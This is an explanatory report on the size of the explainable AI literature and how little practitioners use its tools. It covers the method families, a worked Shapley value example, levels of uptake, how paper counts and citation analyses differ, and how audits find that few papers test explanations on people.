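# The size of explainable AI research and why practitioners rarely use its tools

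## What explainable AI is and what counts as using it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why a machine-learning model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general. A model learns its rule from data, and in a large model that rule consists of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. People in the field call such a model a black box, and they use the same term for a model whose owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces the research back at least to the early 1990s. "Interpretability" is often a synonym for explainable AI, though many researchers reserve the word for work on a model's internal workings.

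The literature on explainable AI is very large, but researchers have complained for years that people who build and check models in practice seldom use what it produces. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers can back up their claims, made an early version of this complaint in an appendix. It said that most existing interpretability tools are "best used by ML [machine learning] researchers for interpretability research" and that only a few packages let a novice inspect a model. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) said that explanations are "often generated and discarded without guiding meaningful action".

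The 2020 claim is a judgement about whom the tools suit, and it comes without figures on use. The 2026 claim is about what happens to an explanation once it exists, so it assumes that somebody ran the tool. In the main text of their report, Brundage and colleagues refer to the "wide use of interpretable tools in sensitive domains". These claims could all be true, because a few tools can be widely used while most are not, and a tool can run every day without anybody acting on its output. Whether practitioners use explainable AI therefore depends a good deal on which tools one means and what one counts as use.

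### The families of method

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. It has three if-then rules and uses only the person's age and number of past crimes. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that is widely used in US courts and takes more than 130 factors. These models help judges, defendants and others who have to make or contest a serious decision, as well as anyone who has to find the fault when a model goes wrong. They are hard to include in a count of XAI tools, because a lender with a short scorecard knows why each score came out as it did without running any explanation software.

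The other families are post-hoc, meaning the explanation is computed after the model is trained. Rudin objects that such explanations can't be fully faithful, that is, they can't accurately reflect everything the model computes. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. This objection applies most strongly to explanations that imitate a whole model, and less to those that report a single fact, such as how one score would change if income rose. Rudin's remedy, using a readable model instead, is also limited to tasks where such a model performs well enough. She finds that it often does for tables of data with meaningful columns. For large language models, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, no known design is interpretable from the start.

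Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels; for a loan application, it is a signed number beside each field. LIME, an early method, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained, and uses that model's weights as the explanation. SHAP, a method and software library that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, calculates the shares using game theory. These methods are intended for developers looking for errors and for experts in some field who want to check a prediction against what they know. Brundage and colleagues describe an error a developer might hope to catch, in which an image model reports a wolf because there is snow in the background. But a heat map shows which pixels mattered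 but not how the model used them, and Rudin gives an example in which the maps for a single photograph looked essentially the same whether the label was "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine an applicant who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change next time. The lender doesn't have to disclose the model to provide one. However, many counterfactuals are true of the same case, and some don't help the applicant. "You would have got the loan if you were 35" may describe the model accurately, but it doesn't help a 60-year-old.

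Data attribution traces an output back to the training examples behind it. Deleting an example and retraining the model shows what that example contributed, but testing every image in a set of 55,000 this way means retraining 55,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid this with a statistical technique that estimates how the model would change if one example counted for slightly more or less. On a simple model that reads handwritten digits, their estimates for the 500 most influential examples closely matched the results of removing each one and retraining. The obvious users are developers looking for bad data. Training sets are now too large to curate by hand, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), and many come from the web with labels by non-experts.

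Concept-based methods describe a neural network's internal activity in terms a person would use. That activity consists of activations, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using only the activations. The direction that separates the two sets of activations represents "striped" inside the model. The method suits analysts or subject experts who already have a concept in mind.

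A sparse autoencoder is a concept-based method for people who don't know in advance which concepts to look for. It is a second network, trained on a large set of the original model's activations while that model stays fixed. It turns each activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero features as $h \approx Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Older methods of this type ran a separate search for every vector, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does not scale to modern language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, states the assumption behind the approach, that each dense vector is a combination of a few unknown vectors. Someone must still work out what each feature means. *Navigating the Concept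 Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to do this, looking up the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and intervening on the model along the feature's direction. The method is mainly for researchers and developers of language models.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. The stripes classifier is a probe used for a particular purpose. A probe can indicate that the information is present and easy to extract, but it does not show whether the model uses that information. The researcher must also choose the property beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as an inherent limit of the approach. Researchers use probes, as do developers who want to monitor a known property while a model is running.

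Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which uses "interpretability" for any work that aims to explain or analyse an AI model, gives the example of a language model that sorts a list. The researcher finds the component that compares items, interferes with it, and checks that two chosen items swap places in the output. Like sparse autoencoders and probes, this work needs access to the model's weights and activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do it. That leaves researchers and AI developers. Some of them only want to know how networks work, and for that reason Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism elsewhere. A study with a scientific purpose hasn't failed just because banks don't routinely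 use it.

### A Shapley value worked in full

SHAP appears often in the evidence on use, especially in finance, and even careful people can misread its numbers. It is based on Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what players earned jointly. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the amount divided is the difference between the model's output for a given case and a base value, which is the output expected without knowing any of the features.

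A credit model might use two features, income and debt. Suppose it gives one applicant a score of 50 with neither feature known, 60 with only income known, 45 with only debt known and 65 with both known. Most models can't run with a field left blank, so "not known" means averaging the output over values the field might have had. The features can be revealed in either order, and each feature's contribution depends on which is revealed first.

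| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = 10 | 65 − 60 = 5 |
| Debt, then income | 65 − 45 = 20 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average | (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 | (−5 + 5) / 2 = 0 |

Income gets 15 and debt gets 0, which together equal the change from 50 to 65. Debt gets 0 even though adding it changes the output both times, once raising it by 5 points and once lowering it by 5. A field that the model ignored would also get 0, and the two would look the same on a chart of SHAP values.

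With more features the rule is the same. Write $F$ for the set of features and $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$; with two features it is always one half. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only this division meets three conditions. The shares and the base value must add up to the output, a feature that is absent from the input must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These conditions do not imply that a feature with a share of zero had no effect.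 A reader who draws that conclusion from the chart has misunderstood the method, even though the arithmetic is correct.

Calculating the exact sum takes a lot of computation because even twenty features give more than a million combinations. The software therefore usually estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

### Four levels of uptake

A practitioner is someone who builds, checks or uses models in real work. Saying that practitioners have taken up a tool could mean at least four things.

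1. Someone runs it. A bank's software computes SHAP values for every loan application and files them with the score.
2. Someone examines the output in regular work. Each week a credit analyst at the bank reads the values for applications that fell close to the cut-off.
3. The output changes a decision or a model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. What helped was reading the results of interpretable models and then reprocessing the data, which exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about where the data came from, and brought significant improvements.
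4. An explanation reaches the person affected. The applicant in the example from Wachter and colleagues hears about the £45,000. They were proposing that lenders do this, and the example is no evidence that any lender does.

A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, a lender can automate its refusal letters so that every applicant gets an explanation that no employee has read.

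A study can easily find high uptake at the first level and low uptake at the third. Suppose the bank computes explanations for 10,000 applications a month, the analyst reads 200 of them, and two lead her to correct an error in the data. In a survey, the bank would report that it uses an explanation method. A researcher who tracked the explanations would find that only 2 in 10,000 changed anything. Both findings are correct. The smaller figure doesn't prove that the tool is a waste, since most checks find nothing and two corrections a month may well justify the cost.

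The third level also requires far more from an organisation. Running a tool takes a free library and a few lines of code, but an explanation changes something only if it contains a surprise and that surprise reaches a person with the authority to act on it. The third level is also harder to observe. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise, so identifying one requires knowing what would have happened without the explanation, which even the analyst may not know.

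### What each kind of evidence can observe

Publication counts measure how much research there is, and citation counts mostly measure whether other researchers build on it. Neither measures uptake at any level. Literature audits code many papers against fixed questions, so they can establish, for instance, how many papers report a test on people. These audits usually record what a paper claims. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to code the papers in their audit, and they restricted it to claims because they did not trust it to judge whether a method truly explains a model.

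In an experiment, researchers show people explanations and measure what those people do. A good experiment can show that an explanation can change a decision, which is the third level, under conditions the experimenter arranged. It can't show that anyone would open the explanation at work. With interviews and questionnaires, researchers can ask about real work at all four levels, but the answers depend on memory and on who agrees to take part, and people who found a tool useful may be more eager to talk about it.

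Firms' answers to regulators can cover many more organisations than a researcher could interview. When a firm names the methods it uses, the regulator learns only that someone runs them, unless it asked for more detail. Someone would have to check what applicants or patients actually receive to establish use at the fourth level. AI developers' reports on their own models are much narrower than a broad survey, but they can describe a single case at the third level in detail, including what the tool showed and what the team then changed. However, the developer chooses which cases to publish and need not mention how often it tried the tool and got nothing from it.

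## How many papers there are and who cites them

Published counts of the explainable AI literature range from about 1,500 papers to more than 18,000. Researchers get these totals by searching bibliographic databases, and the result depends on the database, the search terms, the years covered and which papers they discard afterwards. The complaint about low uptake is that there are many papers but little use, so the actual number of papers matters. It also matters who cites them. If only other explainable AI researchers do, the work hasn't reached neighbouring research fields, let alone banks or hospitals.

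### The main counts

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled 5,199 papers that had appeared by the end of 2022. Jacovi first searched Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers, for twenty terms such as "explainability", "feature attribution" and "saliency", and kept a paper only if its title and abstract contained at least two of them. This gave 3,101 papers, and in a random sample of 100 of them, 99 were about explainable AI. Jacovi then added 766 papers from other people's reading lists and picked 648 by hand from the 2,000 works that the collection cited most. An automatic search through the citations and references of all these papers added 709 more that met the two-term rule, and a final check removed 25.

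*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set of papers to measure how many test their explanations on people. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a commercial database that also covers preprints (papers posted before peer review). They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable", "understandable" or "transparent" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning". The search excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English, and returned 18,254 papers from about a decade.

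Bibliometric studies, which analyse patterns in publication records, give other totals. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) searched the open catalogue OpenAlex for the years 2016 to 2024. They retrieved 3,000 records and kept 1,521 after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. The suspiciously round figure of 3,000 looks more like a limit on how many records they downloaded than the number of papers that exist. They also report the totals of two earlier studies. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring explainable AI*, analysed 4,781 records from Scopus, and Celepkolu and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,961 from Web of Science, another commercial database.

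Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, uses keywords to count papers accepted by six large AI conferences. It lists 405 papers on transparency and explainability in 2025, up from 355 in 2024.

Mechanistic interpretability is hard to count separately because a lot of it never appears at a conference or in a journal. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024), a study of interpretability research on language, points out that much of it comes out on company blogs or discussion sites such as LessWrong. A LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, comes fairly close to counting the part that conferences do accept. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. The model classed 657 of them, or 1.2%, as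 interpretability research related to AI safety, and put general explainable AI in a separate class. The 657 probably include a good deal of mechanistic interpretability, but they would also include safety papers that use other interpretability methods and leave out mechanistic studies with no link to safety.

Sources also differ in what they count as "AI safety". Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, treat interpretability as a separate area of AI safety, alongside robustness and reward learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone for 2019 to 2024. The LessWrong post finds 2,328 safety papers from all institutions.

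| Source | Where it looked | Years | How a paper got in | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar | to end of 2022 | keywords, reading lists and citations, partly by hand | 5,199 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | about a decade | keywords | 18,254 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | 2016–2024 | keywords, then cleaning of records | 1,521 |
| Stanford HAI | six AI conferences | 2025 | keywords | 405 |
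| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | a language model's reading of title and abstract | 657 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | ACL and EMNLP, two language conferences | 2020–2023 | the conference track that accepted it | 477 |

### Why the totals differ

Some of the gap between 5,199 and 18,254 exists because Suh and colleagues published in spring 2025 and could include up to two more years of papers. But even growth of 50% a year for two years would raise 5,199 to only about 11,700, so the search rules must also account for part of the difference.

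One problem is that the terms that now identify a paper as explainable AI are much newer than the research, as Jacovi notes. A 1990s paper on extracting readable rules from a neural network is explainable AI by most definitions, but nobody writing then had reason to use the term "XAI". The Scopus search would also miss a newer paper if its abstract described a sparse autoencoder as a tool for the "mechanistic interpretability of language models" and never mentioned AI or machine learning, because the search requires a word for explaining next to one of those two terms.

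A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and the search by Shrinivasa and colleagues seems to have missed Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP. They searched for "XAI", "explainable AI", "explainability" and "interpretable machine learning", while the paper's title uses the phrase "interpreting model predictions". In Jacovi's collection, the SHAP paper is the second most cited computer-science paper among explainable AI papers in computer science. Yet it isn't among the ten most cited papers that Shrinivasa and colleagues list, although several of those have far fewer citations than one would expect the SHAP paper to have.

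Keywords also have other meanings. Jacovi found "Xai" used as a name. "Saliency" can refer to what catches a person's eye in a picture, and "transparent AI" may refer to a company disclosing its training data. Requiring two terms removes most of these false hits, but also removes relevant papers whose abstracts contain only one.

Application papers are the hardest to classify. Suppose a hospital team trains a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, adds a chart of SHAP values and puts "explainable AI" in the title. A keyword search counts this paper the same way as one that introduces a new method. Researchers apply explainable AI in many fields. In *Research trends and ethical perspectives on explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, Fındık found 433 publications in that specialty alone, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) draws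 on 90 articles.

Whether to count application papers depends on what the total is for. Including them inflates any estimate of how much effort goes into developing explanation methods. They are somewhat encouraging evidence of uptake, because they show that someone outside the group that invented a method has run it. But that person is often a researcher with an existing dataset, and the resulting chart may not have changed how any patient was treated.

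### Correcting a count for errors in both directions

A keyword search makes two kinds of error, and librarians have a measure for each. Precision is the share of the hits that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search found. If a search returns $H$ hits with precision $P$ and recall $R$, it has found $H \times P$ relevant papers, and these make up a fraction $R$ of all the relevant papers that exist. The corrected total is therefore

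$$N=\frac{H\times P}{R}$$

Suppose a search returns 10,000 hits with 80% precision and 50% recall. Then 8,000 of the hits are relevant, and they are half of the relevant papers that exist, so there are 16,000 in total. The raw count of 10,000 underestimates the literature by 6,000 papers, even though it includes 2,000 irrelevant ones.

Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the hits. If 80 out of 100 are relevant, the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%, which puts the total in the example between 14,400 and 17,600 papers. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on papers that the search did not return. Researchers usually collect relevant papers some other way and check how many of them the search found. If recall were 40% instead of 50%, the estimate from the same 10,000 hits would rise from 16,000 to 20,000 papers.

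Jacovi's first search returned 3,101 papers, of which about 3,070 were relevant, judging by the 99% precision in the sample. The finished collection has 5,199 papers, so the first search found about 59% of the relevant ones, or less if the collection is incomplete, which Jacovi thinks likely. Differences in vocabulary can't explain all the missed papers, because the database also failed to return the 709 papers that the automatic pass later added, which met the same two-term rule as the first search.

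There is only indirect evidence of the Scopus search's precision. Suh and colleagues read 253 of the 18,254 papers it found and judged 16 to be off topic, mostly because they discussed the field without presenting a method. At that rate, about 17,100 of the 18,254 would be on topic. However, the 253 were not a random sample, because Suh and colleagues had selected them for terms that suggested testing with people. The search's recall is unknown. If it were as low as 59%, the literature would come to about 29,000 papers. That figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that the usual phrase "thousands of papers" is safe and perhaps an understatement.

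### Growth in size and growth in share

Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, an increase of 77.8% over three years. Growth compounds, so the yearly rate is lower than a third of that. It is the rate $g$ that turns 90 into 160 when applied three times:

$$90\,(1+g)^3=160,\qquad g=\left(\frac{160}{90}\right)^{1/3}-1\approx 0.21$$

At 21% growth a year, the number of papers doubles about every 3.6 years ($\ln 2/\ln 1.211$). Some of the increase may come from a change in categories, because Mosbach and colleagues counted papers from EMNLP's 2023 track "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability papers.

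Explainability's growth rate of 21% a year doesn't by itself show whether researchers are giving the subject a larger part of their attention, because AI research as a whole has also been growing. According to Stanford HAI, AI publications of every kind rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year, though they grew by only 6.3% in 2024. A field that grows by 21% a year inside one that grows by 8.8% increases its share by about 11% a year (1.21/1.088 ≈ 1.11).

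Interpretability only kept pace with the growth of other leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 6,619 in 2023, an increase of 80%, or 21.7% a year. Within ACL and EMNLP, however, Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability grew faster than any other track that existed in both 2020 and 2023. The two results are compatible because large AI conferences expanded quickly in those years, while older language topics expanded more slowly.

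The share may have fallen since 2023. The chart in Stanford HAI's report shows 393 papers on transparency and explainability at its six conferences in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. That is a 3% increase over two years, while the number of papers accepted at three of the six, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose by 85%. Part of the gap could come from relabeling, because researchers who would once have written "explainable" may now write "mechanistic" or "safety", and a count based on a fixed list of keywords would miss their papers. In the LessWrong post's count, safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025, and interpretability is the largest topic among them. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the change is in wording and how much is in interest.

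Publication counts for the most recent year may be too low. In data from Shrinivasa and colleagues, output climbs steeply after 2020, peaks in 2023 and 2024, and drops in 2025. They attribute the drop to records that the database had not yet indexed. Jacovi gives a similar warning about 2022.

### Who cites the work

In Jacovi's collection, explainable AI papers in biology, engineering and law get the largest share of their citations from outside explainable AI. The share is smallest for papers in psychology, business and philosophy, whose readers are mostly other explainable AI researchers. Medical papers on explainability cite computer-science ones far more than the reverse, as one would expect if computer scientists develop methods and medical researchers apply them. Computer-science papers on explainability, in turn, cite psychology ones more than the reverse.

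Mosbach and colleagues give the most thorough account of citations, for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text. They tested the criticism that interpretability research has little influence on how people build new models. They define their subject, "interpretability and analysis", very broadly as any work that aims for a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. A study of where a model makes mistakes can count, even if it offers no method of explanation.

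Mosbach and colleagues started from the papers published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then added every work that these papers cite and every work that cites them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Since 2020 both conferences have had a separate track for interpretability, so a conference paper's track shows its topic. Most papers in the graph were published elsewhere and have no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to assign each of these to one of eleven tracks or "Other" based on its title and abstract.

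The classifier is the weak part of the study. Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low, is 0.61 out of 1. Mosbach and colleagues argue that tracks overlap and that many of the misclassified papers could have gone to either of two tracks. They also tested the classifier on 556 papers they had read themselves. Every paper it labelled as interpretability was correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. They consider this acceptable because they think missing such papers makes their favourable findings conservative.

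For the question of where citations come from, I would expect the opposite.

If the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to other interpretability papers count as coming from outside the subfield. Suppose 50 of 100 citations really come from inside. With recall of 42%, the classifier would identify only 21 of those, so 79 of the 100 would count as coming from outside.

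The main claim can be checked in the graph without the classifier. ACL and EMNLP papers with recorded tracks cite interpretability papers 2,283 times. Of these citations, 846 (37%) come from other interpretability papers and the remaining 63% come from outside, so the main claim holds. Mosbach and colleagues find that interpretability is near the middle of the tracks in how much it cites itself. Interest also varies by track. Interpretability papers receive 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models, but only 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis (detecting opinions in text).

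Mosbach and colleagues compare citations across tracks using the citation success index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another group published in the same year. If one group has papers with 2 and 10 citations and the other has papers with 1 and 5, the first group's paper has more citations in three of the four possible pairings, so its index is 75%. Replacing the 10 with 10,000 would greatly raise the group's average but leave its index unchanged. An interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper from the same year, which is a modest advantage. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

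Interpretability papers also tend to connect other parts of the literature. Mosbach and colleagues measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. The typical interpretability paper scored higher than the typical paper in any other track except large language models.

The results on influence are more mixed. Semantic Scholar automatically marks some citations as "highly influential" for the citing paper. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that had such a citation to one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and over a third of them proposed new methods. This is good evidence that some researchers build on interpretability work, but it covers only the ten most cited papers, and some of the examples count as interpretability only in a loose sense. For instance, several new methods for reducing bias cite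 datasets for measuring stereotypes, which help people evaluate a model but don't explain its outputs.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers from outside the subfield, which include widely used models, methods and datasets. These papers often cite interpretability research, but 28 of them have no highly influential citation to any of it. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that this work acknowledges interpretability findings but is not driven by them. Interpretability research has therefore contributed to many later papers, but its contribution to the ones the rest of the field relies on most is much less clear.

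### What NLP researchers say about its influence

Papers can influence people who never cite them, so Mosbach and colleagues also ran a survey between March and June 2024. They received 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Nearly all respondents (133) considered the research important, and only nine said it had no effect on their own work. Among those outside the subfield, 60% said it gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Their median answer to how often they used concepts from the research in their daily work was "sometimes".

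Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because specialists see the average paper, while outsiders mostly encounter the best ones.

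The answers varied widely by area. Interpretability was rated very important by 72% of respondents for work on bias and by 63% for work on reasoning and factual knowledge. For engineering large language models, which means training and running them, 47% called it somewhat important and 31% not important. This was the least favourable result among the five areas surveyed, and the area is the closest of the five to building systems.

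The survey provides very little information about practitioners. Mosbach and colleagues describe the respondents as researchers and practitioners, but only one chose "NLP practitioner" as an occupation. Another 27 were researchers in industry, and 41% of all respondents were PhD students. Mosbach and colleagues recruited people through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. They acknowledge that the results reflect influence on research more than on industrial applications.

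Another limitation is that the question about daily work covered concepts such as probing and the "residual stream", the running total of information that passes between a language model's layers. Someone who thinks about a model in those terms could truthfully answer "often" without having run an interpretability tool.

### Why a citation is not uptake

People can cite a paper without using it. A background citation, for example, may only support a sentence in an introduction saying that models are hard to understand. Mosbach and colleagues found that the most influential interpretability papers get most of their citations as background, with citations for their methods second. For the most cited papers outside the subfield, methods citations come first and background citations second.

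Ten of the 1,521 papers in the collection of Shrinivasa and colleagues receive about 24% of all the citations, and at least four of the ten are surveys of the literature. Rudin's case for readable models ranks second, with 8,270 citations. A citation count for explainable AI includes all 8,270, although she advises doing without the post-hoc tools that make up much of the field.

Citation counts can also miss real use. A paper that computes SHAP values and cites Lundberg and Lee shows that someone ran the tool, which is the lowest level of adoption. A credit analyst who uses SHAP at a bank has adopted it far more fully, but she doesn't write papers, so her use adds nothing to the count.

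## What the papers propose and how they test it

Most explainable AI papers propose a new way to explain models, and a minority of them test it on people. Literature audits disagree widely about the size of that minority. The lowest figure is 0.7% of papers, and the highest for the field in general is 22%. If 0.7% were right, practitioners would have almost no published evidence that any of these tools help people.

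Researchers can test an explanation in two main ways. In a faithfulness test, they compare the explanation with the model, usually by computer and without participants. In a user study, they show explanations to people and measure how well they do a task or what they think of the explanations. An explanation that passes one kind of test may still fail the other. A loan officer may not understand an accurate chart of how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a heat map that convinces a radiologist may have little to do with what the model computed.

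### What authors at machine-learning conferences claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues audited 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although the ICLR papers come from its 2024 and 2025 meetings. They first kept papers whose abstracts used "explainable", "interpretable" or the matching nouns. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine-learning models, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one that was.

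| What the authors claim to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| Compare their work with existing explanation methods | 74% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new metric for explanations | 17% |
| Define explainability or interpretability mathematically | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |
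| Simulate a user study by computer | 4% |

The shares are averages over six conference meetings, and the one for user studies hardly varies, staying between 9% and 11% at all six.

The figure for definitions matters because nobody can tell whether a method has reached a goal that was never stated. Counterfactual explanations have a stated goal, which is to find the smallest change to the input that alters the output, so a critic can show that the method failed by finding a smaller change. Papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" from a network often don't define what counts as a concept, so a critic has nothing to check. About 20% of the papers emphasise theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory usually dealt with side issues. Still, 11% probably understates how many papers have a clear goal, because the question was whether a paper gave a formal mathematical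 definition, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical.

The wording of the question explains most of the apparent conflict between the 76% for downstream impact and the complaint that explanations seldom lead to action. Gemini was asked whether the authors claimed to show an impact "via experiments", and the examples included debugging a model and improving its performance. A team that uses its own method to find a flaw in a model trained on a public dataset would qualify. That is a change to a model, the third level of uptake, but the tool's inventors made it, and the model may never have had a user.

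To check Gemini's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. There were 20 different questions, so each was checked little more than once on average.

Errors matter most for rare claims. If Gemini missed a third of the user studies and reported no false ones, the true share of papers with a user study would be about 16%. If it found every user study but wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the other papers, the true share would be about 6%. The check on 25 answers can't rule out either case.

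Gemini's answers to two of the questions also seem to fit together poorly. It classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Yet the most common topics were concept-based explanations (31%), mechanistic interpretability (19%) and feature attribution (18%), and most methods of these kinds are post-hoc. Both sets of answers could still be right, since some concept-based models are interpretable by construction and a paper can have several topics. The broad pattern of many new methods and few user studies deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

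### Testing an explanation against the model

An earlier audit, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), has more detail on how authors test their explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing forms of "explain" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and removed workshop papers, tutorials and off-topic work, which left 361. Of those, 312 introduced an explanation method. They read the main text of these papers themselves, but not the appendices.

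Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and 58% measured some property of the explanations. Over the period, the share with measurements rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell.

Examples are weak evidence because authors choose them, and because a sensible-looking explanation may have nothing to do with the model. Nauta and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some heat maps for image models looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. Someone who sees a bird's outline light up will readily believe that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

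One common test of faithfulness is to remove inputs in order of importance. For example, an explanation might rank a credit model's ten inputs for one applicant. The tester replaces the top-ranked input with a neutral value, records how far the score moves, then replaces the second as well, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the score should move faster than when inputs are removed in random order. However, an application with several neutral values may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can move the score. Some researchers retrain the model after each removal to avoid this problem, which takes far more computation.

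In another test, the tester replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones and computes the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same can't have depended on what the model learned. This test can only catch failures, because an explanation that changes may still be wrong.

In a third test, the researcher already knows the right explanation. For example, a researcher might generate loan records in which income alone decides the outcome, train a model until it is almost always correct, and check whether the explanation points to income. The high accuracy is evidence that the model learned the rule. This test can't show whether the explanation method would work as well on a real model, because nobody knows how a real model reaches its decisions.

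Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the 56% of papers that claim a faithfulness test haven't met any common standard. That figure also isn't comparable with the 58% that Nauta and colleagues found, which covers measurement of any kind. Authors in that older sample most often measured whether the explanation agreed with prior knowledge and whether it reproduced the model's outputs. They measured faithfulness to the model's reasoning less often. People most need a faithful explanation when the model has learned something experts would reject, but in that case an explanation that agrees with what experts already believe may be unfaithful.

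Researchers also disagree about whether every method needs a user study. Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments against relying on user studies. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that accurately reports strange model behaviour can score badly. Participants may also blame the explanation for the model's mistake. Studies take time and money, their results are hard to replicate, and testing an early version on users can lead researchers to abandon a good idea before anyone has developed it.

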